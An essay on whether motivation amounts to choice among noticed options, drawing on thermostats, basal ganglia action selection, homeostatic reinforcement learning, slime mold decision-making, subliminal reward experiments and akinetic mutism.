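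Chandaria and colleagues warn that evidence based on humans may not carry over to very different systems. They say that when an indicator doesn't apply to a system, its absence should leave the odds unchanged. Yet they count 35 indicators as absent in the thermostat, including some that involve social life and a history of development, which arguably don't apply to a thermostat. If none of the 35 applied, only the two indicators that the thermostat has would count, and they would raise its probability of being conscious above the starting estimate.

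## How a system with several needs chooses among options

The second half of the proposal is that motivation is choice among noticed options. Testing this claim doesn't require knowing whether a thermostat feels anything, because the claim is about how a system comes to do one thing rather than another.

A basic thermostat doesn't choose among options, because each combination of reading and setting leads to exactly one action, with no alternatives to compare. The same is true of the proportional heater described earlier. It has many possible outputs, but it always gives 400 W when the dial is at 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C. Connecting an air conditioner to the same controller wouldn't create a choice either, because a room can't be too hot and too cold at once, so heating and cooling never compete.

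Now suppose the house also has a dehumidifier, and the wiring can power only one of the two machines at a time. On a cold, damp evening both loops have an error, and each would turn on its own machine. Nothing in either loop determines which machine should run first. Animals have this problem nearly all the time. A deer that is both hungry and thirsty can't graze on the hill while it drinks from the stream below.

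### Holding every action back until one wins

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) write in *The Basal Ganglia* that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems compete for a limited resource at the same time. They begin with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can do only one at a time. Each behavior has a salience, or urgency, which depends on both the surroundings and the animal's internal state. The smell of food and a low store of energy both raise the salience of feeding. Feeding should give way to drinking as thirst grows, and either should stop for even a faint sign of a predator. The animal should also give up on an activity that has succeeded or isn't working.

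An animal that mostly ran from a wolf but also drank a little would do both badly. Redgrave and his colleagues therefore want even a small lead in salience to give a behavior complete control of the muscles, with no interference from competing behaviors. This creates a problem when two needs are about equal. A few mouthfuls of water make thirst the weaker need, so the animal walks to the food. A few bites then make hunger the weaker need, and it walks back. Ethologists call this dithering. The remedy is positive feedback, the same kind that makes a microphone howl. It temporarily strengthens whichever activity is under way, so the animal stays at the stream long enough to have a proper drink.

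A system could choose among competing behaviors by having each one inhibit all the others, which takes n × (n − 1) connections for n behaviors. A central selector needs only 2n, one from each behavior and one back to it. Both designs need six connections for three behaviors, but for ten, mutual inhibition needs 90 and a central selector needs 20. Adding an eleventh behavior takes another 20 connections with mutual inhibition but only two with a central selector.

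Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brains of vertebrates, are such a selector. These structures receive signals from nearly all of the cortex and from several other regions. Their output neurons fire continuously and inhibit the areas that produce movement, which holds back every action by default. When one action wins, these neurons stop inhibiting it but keep inhibiting the rest. The command to move comes from elsewhere in the brain, and the basal ganglia let it through.

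After researchers used drugs to remove the basal ganglia's inhibition of part of a rat's midbrain, the rat seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched its whiskers and, if possible, biting it. When the inhibition stays on everywhere, an animal barely moves unless something very striking happens. These results support the idea that the basal ganglia control which actions are allowed. They are weaker evidence about how one action is chosen over the others, which the paper's general model left unspecified.

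The basal ganglia don't do all the selecting in a brain. Redgrave and colleagues think that selection of some sort happens throughout the brain, often without a part dedicated to it, and they point out that most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. Researchers still use the account, though. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* applies it to the competition between maintaining energy and defending against threats, and *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* uses a version of it to control a robot.

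If the account is right, an animal that drinks while hungry still has a signal for eating in its brain, and would eat if that signal were no longer inhibited. Eating is therefore a real option for the animal. A thermostat that is heating a room has no suppressed signal for doing anything else, and this difference matters for the proposal.

### Votes from control systems

For thirst to compete with hunger, their saliences have to be on a common scale. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series about psychology by the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, tries to explain the whole competition with devices like thermostats. It describes the mind as a collection of control systems, or "governors", including ones for thirst, pain and fear. Each governor casts votes, a metaphor for signal strength, for actions that it predicts will reduce its error. The action with the most votes happens if its lead is large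 enough. Slime Mold Time Mold presents the details as speculation, but is encouraged that it reached a model much like the 1999 model without considering neuroscience.

The series offers two ideas about what determines the number of votes. In the first, a larger error brings more votes. In the second, votes depend on how much an action would change the error, which explains why people avoid touching an electric fence even when they aren't yet in pain.

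The two ideas can lead to different choices. Imagine an animal with a water deficit of 6 units and an energy deficit of 3. A drink would reduce the first by 2, and a meal would reduce the second by 3. If votes equal the size of the error, drinking wins by 6 to 3. If they equal the predicted change, eating wins by 3 to 2, and it would still win if the water deficit were 60. The second rule therefore needs some adjustment, because an animal following it could die of thirst while still choosing to eat. The obvious adjustment is to make a unit of error count for more when the error is already large, and Slime Mold Time Mold does suggest that vital governors might have their own curves relating error to votes.

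Two further rules keep the system from acting too often. A threshold reduces weak votes to zero, so a person who is only slightly hungry doesn't leave the house for a meal. The option with the most votes must also lead by a margin. If a person has 151 votes for drinking coffee and 152 for running to catch the bus, the lead is too small, so they stand still and miss the bus.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and what it means for AI, replied to the series on LessWrong. He agrees that people have innate drives and that feedback control is important in the brain. His main complaint is about emotions, which Slime Mold Time Mold identifies with the error signals of governors. A governor acts to reduce its error, so on this view an angry person should act to become less angry. But angry people often think up more reasons to be angry, and sad and anxious people do something similar. Happiness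 would be an even stranger error signal, since people don't try to get rid of it. Slime Mold Time Mold accepts this and concludes that happiness isn't an emotion. Byrnes replies that the series' clearest examples of emotions, such as needing to pee, aren't what most people call emotions either.

A defender of the view that emotions are error signals could say that anger is the error signal of a system that controls something else, such as how other people treat us, and that staying angry is a way to get an apology. This might explain some quarrels, but it is hard to see what a person corrects by lying awake and going over an insult from years ago. Also, if an emotion were nothing more than an error signal, a thermostat would have an emotion whenever the room was cold. The voting model doesn't depend on this view, because a signal can affect which action wins whether or not it is an emotion.

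Byrnes also doubts that the brain's loops look much like a thermostat's. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus closely related to hunger respond to one hormone from an empty stomach, another from a full gut and a third from fat cells. These neurons affect pain tolerance and body heat production as well as eating. This is feedback in a broad sense, but a single set point and a single comparison would be hard to find in the wiring.

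He suggests that a slightly hungry person compares two plans, going out for a meal and staying in to watch television. Each has advantages, and people generally prefer to save effort, so a little hunger isn't enough to make the person go out. This explanation seems better than a fixed hunger threshold, because the same person might well get up if the food were in the next room. A fixed threshold would keep the person on the sofa in both cases, whereas a comparison of plans takes into account how far away the food is.

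Another of Byrnes's examples is a person who doesn't drink now to avoid needing the toilet later. The relevant governor has no error yet, so Byrnes asks how it could influence the decision, though he allows that he may have misunderstood the model. Under the second idea about votes, the governor could oppose a drink hours in advance because it votes on predicted changes. But it would then need information about films, long car journeys and the effects of tea. Byrnes thinks it more likely that the brain has one general understanding of the world, which predicts a plan's consequences, and a separate process that assesses whether they are good. People know many things that belong to no particular drive, such as how to spell, which is some evidence for his view.

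### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula that puts different needs on one scale. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose. The set points together make up another point. Drive is the distance between the two:

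D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, and likewise for the others. The constants n and m determine how deviations combine. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points and punishing if it takes the body further away.

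When n and m are both 2, this is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The animal with a water deficit of 6 and an energy deficit of 3 has a drive of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.71. A drink that removes 2 units of water deficit reduces the drive to √(4² + 3²) = 5, for a reward of 1.71. A meal that removes 3 units of energy deficit reduces it to √(6² + 0²) = 6, for a reward of 0.71. The table compares this animal with one that has a water deficit of 2 and an energy deficit of 6. The rewards in the table are calculated from unrounded distances.

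| Water deficit | Energy deficit | Drive now | After drinking | After eating | Reward for drinking | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6.71 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.32 | 6.00 | 3.61 | 0.32 | 2.72 |

The first animal should drink and the second should eat, although the water and food are the same for both. The choice reverses because squaring the deficits makes the larger one count for more. If n and m were both 1, drive would be the sum of the deficits. A drink would then be worth 2 and a meal 3 in both rows, so eating would always be the better choice, as it was when votes equaled the predicted change in error.

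The formula also makes one need reduce the value of satisfying another. The meal that gave the first animal a reward of 0.71 would have given it 3 if it had not been thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite a good deal of evidence that real needs compete in this way. Hunger inhibits sexual behavior, for example, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. With Euclidean distance, however, the meal's reward for an animal with no thirst is 3 whether the energy deficit is 3 or 6. Food is actually more rewarding to an animal that has gone without it for longer, so Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the reward is 9 at the smaller deficit and 27 at the larger.

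With Euclidean distance, the first animal in the table would drink twice, eat once and drink again. Both deficits would then be zero, and more food or water would earn a negative reward, so the best option would be to do nothing. The four rewards add up to 6.71, the starting drive. Eating first and then drinking three times gives the same total, as does any other route to the set points, because each reward is the drop in drive from one step to the next. An animal that cared only about the total would therefore have no reason to deal with the more serious deficit first. If each reward counts for 10% less than it would have one step earlier, drinking first is worth 5.72 and eating first is worth 5.59. Keramati and Gutkin prove a general version of this result. As long as animals discount future rewards, the behavior that collects the most reward also best keeps the body near its set points.

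On its own, the formula would make an animal dither. If its water and food deficits are both 5, and each sip or bite removes 1, the animal alternates between water and food one mouthful at a time. A bonus of 0.3 for continuing the current activity is enough to produce the persistence that Redgrave and colleagues asked for. The animal then takes two sips and three bites before it returns to the water.

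Some researchers treat drive itself as motivation. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends the theory, Keramati and Gutkin define motivation as the distance between the present state and the desired one. By that definition, a thermostat in a cold room is motivated, and becomes more so as the room cools. Under the definition being tested here, the thermostat is not motivated, because it has no options to compare. The thirsty animal at the stream is motivated under both definitions.

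### What it takes to notice an option

An animal can't compare an option it hasn't registered. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and gave the animals a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. These animals soon switched to it and kept pecking until they had drunk enough. For the other group, the yellow key sent the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach. Those animals never took to pecking it, even though the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

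The theory explains this by assuming that animals estimate an outcome's effect from its taste and feel. Water delivered through a tube that bypasses the mouth therefore has an estimated effect of zero. If the first animal in the table can get water only through such a tube, drinking is worth 1.71 to its body, but the animal values it at zero and eats instead, for 0.71. Animals can also overestimate an effect. They work for saccharin, which has no calories, because it tastes as if it did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to animals short of salt, where the brain's response to salt depends on both the shortage and the taste.

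This supports the "noticed" part of the proposal and shows that noticing an option takes more than detection. The bodies of the animals with the tube did detect the water. In related tests, animals stopped working for water once they had received a certain total, whether by mouth or through the tube. But the animals with the tube had not connected the key with the relief. To notice an option, a system therefore has to register an action and some estimate of its result, in a form that can affect the selection. A thermostat detects the cold but has no estimate of what heating would do.

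None of this implies that the animal is aware of its options. "Noticed" could mean only that an option entered into the comparison, in which case every selection is among noticed options by definition, and using the word adds nothing about consciousness. It could also mean that the animal is aware of the option, which is a much stronger claim, and the experiment with the tube gives no evidence for it.

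### Selection in a single cell

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can spread over 900 square centimeters and crawl at up to 5 centimeters an hour. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2010), Latty and Beekman used oatmeal of three strengths, each placed either in the dark or in light, which harms slime molds. They gave starved and well-fed slime molds separate tests with choices among these six options.

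One test offered slime molds the strongest food in bright light and a medium food in the dark. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved slime molds chose the better of two options much more often when a third, worse than both, was also present. With a weak food added as the third option, about 80% chose the medium food in the dark and about 20% the strongest food in the light, according to National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. So almost none chose the weak food, but its presence changed how they divided between the other two.

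People do this too, and sellers exploit it by displaying an overpriced item beside the one they hope to sell. Economists call it irrational because the value of two things shouldn't depend on a third that nobody wants. The formula for drive doesn't predict it, since the reward for a drink depends on the animal's deficits and not on what else is available. Latty and Beekman suggest that slime molds value options by comparing them, as many animals seem to. This may not be a mistake. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal can behave this way while gaining food as fast as possible, because the options present now indicate what it is likely to find soon.

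The result is useful for the proposal because it provides a test for noticing that doesn't require a brain. If an option affects the choice without being chosen, the system must have registered it somehow, so by this test the slime mold notices the weak food.

A slime mold's choices need not involve anything like deliberation. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes the cell as a mass of tiny units that expand and contract rhythmically. Food makes nearby units beat faster and softens the cell there, so its contents flow toward the food, while light stiffens the cell and restricts the flow. Neighboring units synchronize, which spreads these effects through the whole body. Because food and light both affect the flow of material, the flow serves as a common currency without any central selector. Reid also warns against reading too much into some of the slime mold's impressive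 feats. For example, it can take the shortest path to food at the center of a maze just by following the chemicals that spread from the food along the corridors.

A slime mold can also avoid a choice that a deer has to make. *Decision-making without a brain* describes how researchers gave slime molds two areas that differed in how much food they contained and where it was. The cell could grow into both at once, and the researchers could see its decision when it stopped exploring one. An animal usually has to decide where to go before it gets there, but a slime mold explores an option by growing part of itself into it. When it needs both protein and carbohydrate, Reid reports, it can spread over several foods in proportions that give it a good diet. Two needs force a choice only when they compete for something the organism can't divide, and a slime mold can often divide its body among the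 options.

### Whether ranking is choosing

The animal in the worked example always picks the option with the higher reward. A skeptic might say that the animal is no more making a choice than the thermostat is, because the deficits and the available options allow only one result. For example, with the drink and meal described above, the animal drinks whenever the water deficit is greater than 1.5 times the energy deficit minus 1.25. A device with two sensors could apply this rule directly, and it would drink and eat at exactly the same times as the animal without registering either option or estimating any reward.

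A new option would distinguish them. Suppose the first animal finds a melon that would remove 2 units of water deficit and 1 of energy deficit. Eating it would reduce the drive from 6.71 to 4.47, a reward of 2.24, which is better than either the drink or the plain meal. An animal that compares estimated rewards will eat the melon. The device's fixed rule doesn't cover melons, so someone would have to redesign the device. If the stream dries up, the animal will eat its meal, while the device may go on trying to drink. These differences are a reasonable basis for saying that the animal chooses and the device doesn't, even though both are completely predictable. They also mean that watching a system in a single situation isn't enough to tell whether it chooses.

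In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the options' values only bias the agent's selection, so it sometimes picks a worse option. Making a thermostat similarly unpredictable, by having it occasionally turn on the heat at random, would not bring it any closer to choosing.

Choosing for a reason still requires more than ranking. The driver described earlier could change her target speed to annoy a passenger, but the animal in the example can't reconsider its set points. A person on hunger strike seems to reconsider hers, since she notices food, needs it badly and doesn't eat it. But her loyalty or pride may simply be another need with a lot of weight. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that self-control may just be social emotions such as shame outweighing the others, and Byrnes thinks this is on the right track. If so, a hunger strike reflects an unusual ranking of needs; otherwise, the proposal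 must either use a stronger notion of choice for people than for deer or treat most animals as unmotivated.

### Strong motives with nothing to choose

A diver who has run out of air is clearly motivated to reach the surface, even though she has no other option to choose from. This is a counterexample to the claim that motivation is choice among noticed options.

A defender of the definition can reply that the diver always has the option of doing nothing. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals have this option and choose it when they have had enough to eat and drink. But if doing nothing counts as a noticed option for every system, the thermostat also has two options, heating and not heating, and the definition no longer excludes it. If doing nothing counts only when a system has registered it as a possibility, the diver may have only one option, because staying down may never occur to her.

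The defender has even less to say about a prisoner who is dying of thirst in an empty cell. He has tried the door and knows that no water is coming. Nothing he can still choose would affect his thirst, but he wants water more than he has ever wanted anything. He is like the animals with the tube, which stopped pecking when no key seemed to bring them water. Anyone judging their motivation by their behavior would have concluded that they weren't thirsty.

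Because the definition is based on the choice, it also leaves out motives for the options that weren't chosen. While the first animal in the table is drinking, the meal is still worth 0.71 to it, and it would start to eat if someone took away the water. It was motivated to eat all along, but less strongly than to drink. The definition may also count choices with hardly any motive behind them. Someone who takes one of two identical cans from a shelf has chosen among noticed options, but nothing made her want that can more than the other.

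Choice is nevertheless a good way to measure motivation. To find out how much a rat wants food, researchers require more lever presses for each pellet than for the one before, and record when the rat gives up. Rats continue for longer when they are hungrier or the reward is larger. The method works because the rat can stop at any time. The point at which it stops reveals the strength of a motive it already had, much as a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand reveals that they were already conscious.

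The counterexamples suggest changing the definition slightly, so that motivation is whatever gives a possible action weight in the selection, and choice is the result when more than one action has weight. The diver would then be strongly motivated to do the one thing she can, and the animal at the stream would be motivated to eat as well as to drink. The prisoner's thirst would give great weight to drinking if he had any way to drink. This definition fits the broad sense of motivation as whatever makes a system pursue one course of action rather than another.

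Some very simple machines meet the amended definition of motivation. A controller that estimates how much the heater would reduce one error and how much the dehumidifier would reduce the other, then powers whichever would help more, gives weight to two registered options. It could add a third machine to the comparison without a redesign. It is motivated under both the original and the amended definitions, although it would come to no harm if the house stayed cold and damp all winter. Anyone who objects to calling it motivated has to identify something it lacks other than options or a way of ranking them.

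## Whether awareness and motivation can occur apart

A controller that weighs heating against drying may lack awareness. If only something aware can have a motive, the controller merely behaves as if it had one. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella comes close to saying that motives require awareness. He thinks consciousness exists so that an animal can settle conflicts between the things it is inclined to do, which would make awareness part of how the animal chooses.

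### Conflicts over the muscles

Morsella's passive frame theory starts from the competition among behaviors for control of the muscles. The competing inclinations affect one another in the conscious field, which is everything someone is aware of at a given moment. In *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*, Morsella and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano count percepts, urges, memories and mental images among the "action options" in the field. Someone carrying a hot dish has an urge to drop it, but she also sees the floor and remembers her guests, so she holds on until she reaches the table.

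Another of Morsella's examples is holding one's breath underwater. A swimmer has an urge to inhale and an inclination not to, and both involve the same muscles. According to the theory, she can take both into account only because she is conscious of both. Without consciousness, one would control the muscles regardless of the other, and she might breathe in water.

The pupil can also receive conflicting signals, since bright light narrows it and fear widens it. But a frightened person in bright light feels no struggle in her pupils. The iris is made of smooth muscle, which people can't move at will, so these signals don't compete with any voluntary plan. Swallowing is a closer comparison because it relies partly on skeletal muscle, which people can move at will. They still swallow hundreds of times a day and hardly notice. Once a swallow starts, it runs through a fixed sequence, and the brain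 usually sends the throat no conflicting commands. A patient whose dentist has told her not to swallow soon becomes very aware of the urge, as the theory predicts.

Conflicts within perception don't seem to require the field either. If a film shows a mouth forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da" and don't notice any conflict between what they saw and what they heard.

Morsella and Graziano cite anarchic hand syndrome as evidence that consciousness combines information in the brain. A patient's hand may take an object that belongs to someone else or unbutton a sleeve for no reason. These movements are skilled but don't suit the situation, and Morsella and Graziano think action looks like this when it is cut off from consciousness. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the brain injury may have damaged whatever combines information and separately caused the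 patient's lack of conscious intention.

The theory also can't be true of every system that settles conflicts. A slime mold weighs food against harmful light, and a simple controller can decide whether the heater or the dehumidifier gets the power. Morsella can reply that he is describing how evolution happened to build brains like ours, not how an engineer would have to do it. *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness* asks why a machine couldn't select actions without claiming to be conscious. Its answer draws on Graziano's own theory: a brain that controls its attention needs a simplified model of that attention, and this model leads people to say that they are aware. A controller with no attention to manage wouldn't need the model, so on this account it needn't be conscious.

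Even in people, the theory ties motivation to awareness less closely than it first appears. The swimmer's urge to inhale comes from unconscious mechanisms that monitor her blood, and other unconscious mechanisms turn the contents of the field into movement. Earl (2014) similarly argues in *The biological function of consciousness* that consciousness is only the information supplied to a mechanism that works out flexible responses. He describes two researchers who swung a hammer at a point of light that flashed in front of them. When the light flashed during a rapid eye movement, they weren't aware of seeing it, but they hit the spot as quickly and accurately as when they were aware of it.

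On Morsella's account, awareness is necessary only when motives conflict. A single unopposed urge can move the body without it, as when someone snatches her hand from a hot stove.

### Taking time to learn

In *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, Bryson (2012) proposes that conscious attention helps an animal learn to choose better in future, and doubts that awareness is mainly for choosing the present action. She thinks the main drawback of conscious attention is the time it takes. Much of her evidence comes from an experiment on aging in which monkeys learned an ordered series (A beats B, B beats C and so on) and then chose between items such as B and D. Younger monkeys took longer when the two items were close in the series. Old monkeys took the same time with every pair, and were faster than the younger ones and just as accurate. But when the experimenters changed which choices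 earned a reward, the old monkeys failed to learn the new rule.

Bryson infers that the younger monkeys used the extra time to check for a better answer, though they didn't need it to make the choice, and that they checked for longer when they were less certain. An old monkey has survived by doing what it already does, so it has less reason to check. She finds a similar pattern in rats, which learned a touchscreen task only after researchers slowed them down by putting an obstacle in front of the screen.

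If Bryson is right, a monkey that picks the rewarded item out of habit may be motivated by the reward while giving the choice hardly any conscious attention. She acknowledges that nobody has yet shown in the laboratory that the extra time goes with a feeling of awareness. Without that evidence, the monkeys' behavior shows that choosing can continue after learning has stopped, but not which of the two is conscious.

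Consciousness may well have both the use Morsella proposes and the one Bryson proposes, since some everyday cases fit one theory better and some fit the other. A free diver who has held her breath thousands of times has little left to learn from doing it again, but she still feels a powerful urge to breathe, which fits Morsella's theory better. Bryson's is a better fit for a magic trick, which holds the attention of an audience that has nothing to do but sit there.

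### Squeezing for coins that nobody saw

Experiments can test more directly whether motivation needs awareness by offering people a reward they can't report. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers in a brain scanner to squeeze a hand grip. Before each squeeze, a picture of a one-pound or one-penny coin appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, masked by another image before and after it. A column of fluid on the screen rose with the force of the squeeze, and the higher it rose, the more of the coin's value the volunteer kept.

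In a preliminary test, people said they saw only the mask when a coin was shown for 17 or 50 milliseconds, but they consistently saw the coin at 100 milliseconds. The volunteers nevertheless squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, pounds also produced a larger response in the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia, and a larger change in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal. At 17 milliseconds, only the force differed. These effects grew gradually as the coins were shown for longer, whereas people went from almost never seeing the coins at 50 milliseconds to almost always seeing them at 100.

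Pessiglione and colleagues also showed the volunteers the masked coins again and asked which coin each one was. They then looked only at situations in which people did no better than chance, and the pounds still had a stronger effect. This kind of selection can mislead, as the psychologist David Shanks (2017) explains in *Regressive Research*. Suppose everyone can identify the coin 60% of the time. On a test of 30 coins, about one person in six will get 15 or fewer right through bad luck and appear to be guessing. Selecting low scorers therefore doesn't guarantee a group that saw nothing.

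Later studies have mostly supported a small effect, though not in every task. *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements* reports that people put more effort into moving their eyes to targets when a cue they couldn't consciously see signalled a larger reward, but the effect was strongest when they could see the cue clearly. *Influence of Supraliminal Reward Information on Unconsciously Triggered Response Inhibition* reports that visible high rewards helped people hold back a response, but hidden ones didn't. A student thesis from Utrecht University, *No Evidence for Unconscious Reward Priming Effects on Performance*, also found no effect, and argues that the usual ways of measuring awareness have basic flaws.

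*When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently* reports a result that supports Morsella. When people could see that a coin was valuable, they did better on a memory task, but only if they had a chance of winning it. When the coin flashed by too quickly to see, they tried harder even for money they couldn't win. Apparently, an unseen reward could raise their effort, but they had to be aware of the reward to take account of whether the effort was worthwhile.

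### Faces and a fruit drink

In a second well-known experiment, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tried to influence people's feelings as well as their behavior (*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, 2005). The 39 students first rated their thirst, then judged whether a series of faces with neutral expressions were male or female. Just before each one, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. These hidden faces were all happy for some students, all angry for others, and all neutral for the rest. After eight of these hidden faces, the students could pour and drink as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked.

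| Thirst | Drunk after angry faces | Drunk after neutral faces | Drunk after happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Average | 23 ml | 27 ml | 32 ml |
| Low | 34 ml | 26 ml | 17 ml |

These amounts are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the students, and only the differences in the top row were statistically significant. The students did not report feeling any better or worse. If anything, the thirsty ones rated their mood slightly lower after the happy faces. Winkielman and colleagues later tested whether the students could recognize the hidden faces. The students were right 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

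The effect looks large for faces that nobody noticed, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Only about 13 students saw each type of face, and not all of them were thirsty. The faces had no significant effect on the students as a whole, so the result depends entirely on the difference that thirst made. When the experimenters repeated the procedure later in the same session with the opposite expressions, they found no effect. They suggest that the students may have become used to the faces. That is possible, but half of the data still didn't show the effect.

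A follow-up that Winkielman co-wrote, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, again found that people drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, especially when thirsty, and again found no change in mood. It acknowledges that much larger samples would be needed to show that mood did not change. The claim of unconscious emotion depends on mood staying the same as much as on the difference in drinking.

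The older research behind the drink study is weaker. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) examines a much-cited 1993 experiment in which hidden faces changed how much people liked Chinese characters. The main evidence came from two studies with 32 participants each. In the first, all four comparisons only just reached statistical significance, and the two control conditions fell exactly halfway between the happy and angry ones. That can happen by luck, but it is also what one would expect if the researchers had tried several analyses and reported the best. The blog's author tried to produce similar effects and failed. These problems don't test the drink study directly, but they make its result less likely to be right than it would seem on its own.

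### Wanting and liking

In their second study, Winkielman and colleagues gave 29 students a single sip of a drink. Thirsty students who had seen happy faces wanted about another half cup, while those who had seen angry faces wanted only another sip or two. If asked immediately, the thirsty students who had seen happy faces would also have paid 38 cents for a can, compared with 10 cents for those who had seen angry faces. But they did not rate the drink as more delicious than the angry-face group did.

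Kent Berridge, one of the experimenters, had already separated these two reactions in animals. He uses "wanting" for whatever makes a reward attractive enough to pursue, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying on how much an animal eats. In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they still licked their lips when sugar water reached their tongues. Two years later, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported the opposite in rats that ate more while an electric current stimulated the hypothalamus. The current made the rats gape at food more often but did not make them lick their lips more.

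*Measuring anhedonia*, a paper on the loss of interest or pleasure in life, likewise treats pursuing a reward, enjoying it and learning about it as separate abilities. Someone may stop seeing her friends because she no longer enjoys their company, or because she can't bring herself to go out, even though she would still enjoy the evening if a friend picked her up.

Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking shows that motivation doesn't always come from pleasure, but it doesn't show that motivation can occur without any feeling. A smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still feel a strong craving for one, and a craving is an experience. The rats in his experiments couldn't report whether their wanting felt like anything.

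People who take very small doses of a drug come closer to wanting something without feeling that they want it. In *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, the philosopher Tom Cochrane cites an experiment in which cocaine users could choose between a weak dose of cocaine and salt water. They said they couldn't tell the two apart, but they chose the cocaine more often. Cochrane accepts that a positive or negative state can influence behavior unconsciously if it is too weak to win the competition for attention. Hidden coins and faces are weak influences too, so none of these experiments counts against his view that strong positive or negative states become conscious.

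Winkielman and Berridge (2004) argue in *Unconscious emotion* that the brain systems for basic positive and negative reactions evolved before those for conscious awareness. If so, some of our ancestors may have pursued food and fled from danger without feeling anything. The hypothesis is reasonable, but showing hidden faces to conscious students can't test it.

### Awake with nothing to say

The opposite case would be someone who is aware but has no motives. The most extreme candidates are people with akinetic mutism, a condition that can follow damage to the frontal lobes or deeper brain regions. They are awake and not paralyzed, and their eyes may follow someone across the room, but they hardly move or speak.

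Cochrane quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a woman known as L, who was in this state for several months. She occasionally pulled up her bedcovers but showed no emotion, whatever her family or the hospital staff did. After she recovered enough to answer questions, she could recall no particular experience from that time. She said she had never been afraid or anxious, and had never wished to communicate.

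Cochrane concludes that people with severe akinetic mutism have lost consciousness along with their motives. He relies on an observation by the philosophers Will Davies and Neil Levy that recovered patients describe only absences, such as a lack of fear or thought, and never what the state was like. Damasio also thought L hardly had a mind during her illness.

The philosopher Colin Klein disagrees. In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017), he describes severe akinetic mutism as an inability to form and maintain intentions, which is compatible with being conscious. Another patient's report supports him. In 1983, Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who, after recovering from a stroke, said she had been able to follow the conversations around her but hadn't replied because she had nothing to say and nothing had seemed to matter. The neurologist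 C. Miller Fisher also noticed that some such patients who ignored a doctor at the bedside would talk to the same doctor by telephone, so a lack of understanding couldn't explain their silence.

L's report is harder to use as evidence than either side suggests. If she remembered being calm, she was having experiences at the time. If she only failed to remember any fear, she may have had experiences that her damaged brain never stored, or she may have had none. Pulling up the covers was a response, but it doesn't settle which of these is right.

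Cochrane treats L's condition, some epileptic seizures and late-stage Alzheimer's disease as evidence that consciousness might depend on states such as hunger and emotion. In all three, consciousness and these states seem to disappear together. But these conditions disrupt much of the brain, so they could remove both even if neither depends on the other.

### Knowing what a reward is worth

Some people with severe apathy can still answer questions, so there is much less doubt that they are conscious. *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia* (Dominique Laplane and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Left alone, they might do nothing for hours without getting bored, and one described his mind at such times as a blank. They could still do a task when someone gave them one, and their intelligence was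 largely intact.

This damage affects structures that may let one action through while holding back the others, so the patients may simply be unable to release their movements. Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Disconnecting Force from Money*, using a hand grip and money as Pessiglione had done, but with rewards that everyone could see. They compared 13 apathetic patients with basal ganglia damage to 13 patients with Parkinson's disease. The apathetic patients squeezed harder when someone told them to, and larger sums of money changed their skin conductance as usual. But unlike the patients with Parkinson's disease, they did not squeeze harder for more money.

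The apathetic patients could produce the force, knew what was at stake and seem to have reacted to it emotionally, but they didn't adjust their effort to the value of the reward as people usually do. Pessiglione's volunteers did adjust their effort, even though, if the awareness tests were sound, they didn't know what the reward was. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that knowing how much an action is worth and being moved by its worth depend on partly different processes in the brain.

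### Pain that does not bother anyone

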